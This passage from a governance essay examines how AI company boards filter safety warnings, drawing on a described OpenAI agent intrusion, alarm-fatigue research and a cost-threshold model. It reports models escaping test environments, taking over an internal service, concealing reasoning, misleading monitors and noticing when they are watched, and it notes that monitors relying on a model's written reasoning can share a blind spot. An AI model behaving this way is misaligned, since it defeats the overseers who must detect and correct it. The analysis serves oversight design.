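But three months is about twice as long as OpenAI had between the first sign of trouble and the intrusion. A disclosure in late May might have reached directors at the end of June, or only after the intrusion, depending on when the quarterly report went out. The channel also depends on an employee recognising the danger, since on-call staff who think an alert is harmless have no reason to disclose it.

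Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. A committee would give people a place to send warnings, but BP's board also had one before the Texas City refinery explosion.

### Going round management

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The three then wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also say that they followed the norms of the time in dealing with outside organisations, and that employees can no longer tell what conduct the company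 allows.

OpenAI answered on 9 October. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and said the breach went beyond what the letter described. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

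The dismissals could still affect what reaches the board, even if OpenAI is right about all three. An employee deciding whether to report a problem cannot see the investigation's findings either, and may stay silent because the risk is hard to judge. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations and promises to investigate them. Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 25 per cent for this, because the framework contained no promise to protect people from retaliation.

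The letter also shows that an informal route existed. Balesni writes that he discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with directors and senior executives while he worked there. Such conversations can include details that a summary leaves out, but they depend on personal connections.

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had taken other security concerns to executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of the Reuters report. These included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. One source said that in August the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. This came after the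 July intrusion, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings influenced the decision.

The report also has the selection problem that affects every search for old warnings. The security warnings attracted new attention in October, after police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Nobody has said how many warnings about other subjects the board had received.

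### Risk reports on unreleased models

Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before the public sees it. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report for this period, partly based on what Anthropic already publishes. The developer would have to argue that the model is safe to use internally, addressing whether it could cause serious harm undetected, whether it shows any inclination to do so, and whether its permissions and the company's monitoring would allow it to. The report would also have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

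Their proposal allows for specific warnings. Developers would list incidents in which a model behaved in a worrying way, with a "deliberately low" threshold for inclusion. An agent on a forbidden message board would qualify. A low threshold is easier to accept in a periodic report than in an alarm system, because a false alarm adds a paragraph to the report instead of stopping a test.

A significant unforeseen incident would require the developer to update its safety argument within 14 days, which would have been too slow to help in July. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July had triggered the requirement, the update would have been due on 19 July, six days after the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended. The observation in late May could have made an update due around mid-June, but only if someone had seen a rule-breaking agent as significant at the time. The reports would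 go to regulators, so directors would have to arrange to receive them too.

### Assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose another route, in which independent assessors work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The assessors would check whether monitors cover the important activity of AI agents, and whether staff escalate and review the alerts properly. The second check matters most for the board because it tests the process that determines which warnings reach it.

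The proposal has three levels of escalation. A senior employee responsible for safety would first answer for the company's response to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Particularly serious concerns would eventually go to a government body if the company's own arrangements had failed. Assessors would also publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information from these reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

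Outside assessment has been tried twice. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The first trial suggests that outsiders can find faults before an accident. Neither trial shows whether a board would act on an assessor's warning if the company's executives disagreed.

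OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds. For directors, the most important term in any such agreement is whether assessors may bring them an urgent finding without an executive's permission.

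California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case makes public the records of the other 79, outsiders could begin to see how much the warnings before July stood out. They would still need records of the false alarms, which a prosecutor has little reason to collect.

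## How an AI board could filter risk signals

On-site assessors, quarterly disclosures and private conversations could all bring more warnings to the directors of an AI company. But if the directors get too many, they may stop reading them carefully. Refinery operators and hospital nurses have had this problem with alarms for decades, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

### Alarm fatigue

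On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive alarms among the failings because they made the operators' response less effective. The operators' screens also gave no overview of the plant, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

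Engineers now design alarm systems with the help of two documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The second, usually called EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects limits from the 2016 version of the standard and the third edition of the guide. Under these limits, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and no more than ten in any ten minutes. More than ten is an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in one. At Milford Haven, alarms came at about 25 times the ten-alarm limit.

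Hospital monitors also produce huge numbers of alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

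In a children's hospital, only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, or about one in 235, according to *Study* (Becker's Hospital Review). After statistical adjustment, nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes. A nurse who knows that nearly all alarms need no action may be sensible to finish another task first.

Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention to alarms when most of them need no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore unreliable alarms, but that there was little evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals. They compared monitor data with video from patients' rooms, as The Hospitalist describes, and found that nurses responded more slowly after more alarms that needed no action.

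A later study found a much smaller effect for severe alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a severe alarm in 11 seconds and a less severe one in 132. At the rates the team calculated, an extra 250 alarms an hour would add about two seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for the others. The team measured how quickly staff confirmed an alarm but not whether they then did the right thing, and could not tell which alarms were false.

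The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93 per cent of nurses said that alarm fatigue had led to alarms being silenced or ignored. This suggests a larger problem than the Swedish result does, but the two are compatible if staff mainly neglect alarms they consider minor. That habit would be dangerous for a company because early signs of serious trouble often look minor, as the alert of 27 June did to OpenAI's on-call staff.

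### From alarms to directors' papers

These response times are weak evidence about directors, who have days or weeks to read a paper. Directors are more likely to err by accepting a reassuring summary than by reacting a minute late. They can also change what information they receive, which a nurse on duty usually cannot do.

The reasoning behind the limit of one alarm in ten minutes is more useful to a board than the number. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Directors could work out their own limit in the same way. Suppose a safety committee holds six three-hour meetings a year and spends half of that time on warnings. If it takes an hour to understand a serious warning, question the people involved and decide what to do, the committee can deal with nine a year. If managers send it 103, each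 will get about five minutes.

Engineers also define an alarm as a signal that requires the operator to act. Many papers that directors receive "for information" would not meet that definition. Directors still need background figures, such as BP's count of leaks, but they should receive them separately from warnings that call for a decision.

### Two filters and a second check

Suppose an AI developer logs 2,000 warnings a year from its monitors, employees and users, and four of them precede serious harm, a base rate of 0.2 per cent. A loose filter passes 90 per cent of the true warnings and 5 per cent of the empty ones to the board. A strict filter passes 50 per cent of the true warnings and 0.5 per cent of the empty ones. The developer could also use the loose filter and have an independent reviewer, with the same pass rates, check whatever gets through.

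| Filter | Warnings sent up each year | Share that are true | True warnings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 103 | 3.5 per cent | 0.4 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 per cent | 2 |
| Loose, then an independent check | 8 | 39 per cent | 0.8 |
| The same two checks with a shared blind spot | 7 | 33 per cent | 1.6 |

The figures are averages, so 0.4 means two missed warnings every five years. With the second check, the company sends directors fewer papers than with the strict filter and misses fewer than half as many true warnings, but it has to carry out 103 checks a year. It also misses more true warnings than it would with the loose filter alone, because either stage can reject them.

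The second check is this useful only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A reviewer who reads the same summary and makes the same assumptions will tend to pass the same empty warnings. If both checks made exactly the same mistakes, all 103 would still reach the board.

The last row of the table assumes that one of the four true warnings is of a kind that neither check can recognise. The number missed doubles, but the directors would hardly notice, because the board receives seven papers instead of eight and a third of them are true. Tests on familiar kinds of warning would still show that each check catches 90 per cent.

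TEPCO sent its tsunami estimate for review to the engineering society that had written the existing method, so the review was not fully independent. An AI company could have a similar problem if a monitor and a human reviewer both rely on the reasoning a model writes out. If the model conceals its reasoning, both can miss the same misbehaviour, but a second reviewer who works from network records could still notice it. Adding reviewers after the first filter does not help with warnings the filter has already discarded, so the company also needs a way for warnings to bypass that filter.

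### When a warning deserves action

Let p be the chance that a warning is true. If it is true, acting on it gains B, the loss averted after paying for the action. If it is empty, acting wastes C, the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose that pausing a training run costs $20 million and would avert a net loss of $500 million if the warning were true. A pause is justified if the warning has more than a 20/520, or 3.8 per cent, chance of being true. A warning that has passed only the loose filter has a 3.5 per cent chance, which is slightly too low.

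A $50,000 check is worth running if the chance that the warning is true is at least 0.23 per cent, about a sixteenth of the threshold for pausing. This assumes that the check catches 90 per cent of true warnings and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false ones, which leads to needless pauses costing an average of $1 million for each false warning checked. Without these errors, the threshold would be only one in 10,000.

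| Chance that the warning is true | Best response on these figures |
|---|---|
| Below 0.23 per cent | Record it |
| 0.23 to 27 per cent | Check it, and pause if the check confirms it |
| Above 27 per cent | Pause at once |

Above 27 per cent, waiting for the check is a mistake, because the check would wrongly clear one true warning in ten. The table also assumes that no harm happens during the check. If harm could come within hours, the company should pause sooner, or pause briefly while somebody investigates. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar.

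The boundaries depend heavily on the stakes. If the loss were ten times as large, a chance of about one in 4,300 would justify a check, and the company should check all 2,000 warnings. People often know B only roughly, but they can still ask whether a cheap check should require as much evidence as an expensive shutdown.

### Choices in building the filter

The simplest protection against both hindsight and wishful thinking is to decide in advance which events must be reported to the top, as Hopkins recommended after the Longford explosion. But people tend to write such triggers with the last accident in mind and to waive the ones that keep going off, as Mulloy did before Challenger. As a partial remedy, alarm engineers let an operator "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a set time, after which it returns. A board could likewise give every waiver an expiry date and ask how often managers had renewed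 it.

Counting similar warnings can reveal a pattern that no single report shows. OpenAI had two incidents involving the same internal service within eight days, but such a pair can occur by chance. If 2,000 warnings a year fell at random on 200 systems, about four systems would have two or more in any eight days. The count should therefore reflect severity. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to start by fixing "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because this is easy and greatly reduces the load. But a persistent report about a cracked weld would look much like one of these in a tally, so a company must investigate before it dismisses a repeated warning as a nuisance.

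Writers of warnings should also state their uncertainty, preferably as a range of probabilities with the evidence that would change it. President Ford received no such range in 1976. But someone who knows that the threshold is 4 per cent may write 5 to get a hearing, or 3 to avoid trouble. The company can discourage this by recording each estimate before anyone discusses it, and by asking two people to make their estimates separately. Four harmful events a year are also too few to show quickly whether anyone's estimates are accurate.

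Some warnings need a direct route to the board, because the managers who run the filter may have a reason to stop them. The route will attract personal grievances and repeat complaints, and managers may resent it, but it can be worth having even if most of the warnings it brings are empty. If it brought ten extra empty warnings a year and caught three in ten of the true ones that the two checks miss, just over 2 per cent of the warnings arriving this way would be true. That share would be more than 4 per cent if the checks had the blind spot described earlier. Both figures are well above the threshold for a check. Ten more papers would overload a committee that can handle nine, so the company would need someone outside management to investigate the warnings first.

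Filters also tend to loosen over time. A junior doctor told Johansson and colleagues that putting a patient on a monitor was easy, while taking the patient off was a more active decision. Similarly, a director who asks for a new report after an incident rarely asks later to have it removed. A yearly review could require someone to justify each regular report by naming a decision it might change.

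### Confidential reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator began a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over as a neutral intermediary in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, or ASRS, accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts remove details that would identify the writer and send alerts about hazards. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes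 or accidents.

AI developers have similar reasons to share near misses. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped test environments much as OpenAI's had, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). An engineer at one company who found agents using a message board could have alerted the other companies through a neutral body, without any company publishing anything.

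Copying ASRS would be difficult. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular training run, so removing names might not hide who wrote a report. The details that make a report useful could also be trade secrets. A larger difference is that pilots mainly feared the regulator, which could promise not to punish them, whereas AI researchers mainly fear their employer. Companies would have to promise not to dismiss anyone for reporting, and someone would have to enforce the promise. A voluntary system is mainly useful for finding unfamiliar dangers. It cannot measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and kept quiet.

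### Testing the filter

The board can tell how many false alarms a filter lets through from the warnings it receives. The filter's misses are much harder to find because they are among the warnings it discarded.

The company could test the loose filter by re-reading a sample of the roughly 1,897 warnings it discards each year. Suppose reviewers re-read 100 of them at random and find none that were true. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, up to about 3 per cent of all the discarded warnings, or some 57, could still be true. The whole log contains only four true warnings, so this result rules out almost nothing. Even a filter that discarded all four would pass the test about four times in five.

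Re-reading warnings is more useful for finding out why people discard them. Reviewers could concentrate on warnings that somebody nearly escalated and on those about the most dangerous systems. They should receive discarded and escalated warnings mixed together, without being told which are which or what happened next. Otherwise, they may defer to the earlier decision, or find fault with it because they know the outcome.

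Planted warnings give a better estimate of the hit rate, the share of true warnings that get through. The company writes realistic reports of serious problems, submits them where real ones would arrive, and counts how many reach the right person. If 18 of 20 get through, the true hit rate is probably between 68 and 99 per cent. If 180 of 200 get through, the range narrows to roughly 85 to 94 per cent, but that many fakes would add a tenth to the year's workload and might cause alarm fatigue.

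The test should cover the whole route a warning takes, including on weekends. If warnings have to pass through five people and each would pass on 90 per cent of the true ones, only 59 per cent of true warnings will reach the top. Testing each person separately could miss this problem. Someone senior must know which warnings are planted, so that a fake does not stop a training run or distract staff from a real emergency.

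Planted warnings can only cover dangers that people have thought of, and employees may learn to recognise them. Outside assessors can help with both problems because they bring different expectations, and Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one possible arrangement. These assessments take staff time and can expose commercial secrets, so a company will want to limit them.

Before changing a rule, the company can also test the new version on last year's log. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests the same exercise for alarms. The log contains almost 2,000 empty warnings, so it would give a good estimate of how many false alarms the new rule would produce. It would give a much less reliable estimate of misses, because only four of the warnings were true and the people writing the rule already know which they were.

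### A warning whose outcome nobody knows

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about powerful models the companies had not released. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, they said that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given the people monitoring them misleading explanations, and that the models were sometimes impossible to control in tests. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several feared executives would put profit first and had lost touch with how severe the risks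 were.

A director who read this in November could not know whether it would look prophetic or exaggerated a year later, but could still ask the four questions about it.

Similar warnings had been appearing for more than two years. In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). In February 2026 Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that researchers had resigned from both companies. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

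These warnings are not independent, because the same people may have contributed to several of them and each makes it easier for a reporter to find more worried employees. The 2024 group complained mostly about the company's priorities and its restrictions on former staff, while the people interviewed in November described how particular models behaved. So reading the 2024 letter as a forecast of the Hugging Face intrusion probably gives it too much credit. The interviews also do not show how many of the companies' other employees shared these fears. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reports that some experts believed people could keep control even if the models became much more capable.

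Some of the evidence comes from people who are named or have little reason to exaggerate. In August Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. A director should ask how many test runs produced the 19, because 19 in 50 runs would be much more alarming than 19 in 50,000.

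Other statements are harder to use. The New Voice of Ukraine paraphrased Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as writing in September that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years. "Nonzero" covers both one in a billion and one in two, so it doesn't help a board choose between a check and a shutdown. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the more practical point that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them. If he is right, two tests of the same model can miss the same problem, however different their designers are.

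The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for one model to improve security. Neither announced a general halt, and Exame reports that OpenAI had released two new models a week earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that withholding a model from the public leaves some of the danger in place. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company was using an unreleased model "heavily" for its own work and had no plans to release it.

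The threshold rule can help a board choose between responses. Suppose that halting training for some months would cost $3 billion and avert a net loss of $30 billion if the warning were true. The halt would be worthwhile if the chance that the warning was true exceeded 9 per cent. For a $10 million independent examination with the same error rates as before, the threshold would be only 0.6 per cent. Since chief scientists and anonymous researchers describe the same weakness in monitoring, it is hard to argue that the chance is lower than that.

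The case for a halt is less clear, partly because nobody knows p and partly because B, the loss that the halt would avert, may be much smaller than the harm people fear. If competitors would soon train an equally dangerous model, a halt by one company might avert only a tenth of the loss, and the threshold would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. An agreement among developers would lower it again. If the feared loss is human extinction, B becomes so large that, under the rule, almost any probability justifies a halt. The decision then depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk and what other dangers it might create, both of which have to be estimated separately.

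Directors would start by examining the most specific claims. They could ask which models had concealed their reasoning, how often, and how anyone found out. They could also have someone compare the models' explanations with independent records of what the models did. Before the results arrive, each director should write down an estimate of the danger and the finding that would lead them to support a halt. An inquiry could later use those notes to see what the board believed at the time.

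It is not known whether the employees raised these concerns with their managers or directors before speaking to Axios. The boards can find out by searching their companies' logs for each claim in the article, which would also test their filters with almost no effort. If someone discarded a logged claim, the directors can ask who did so and by what rule. If a claim is missing from the log, they should ask why employees were more willing to tell a reporter.
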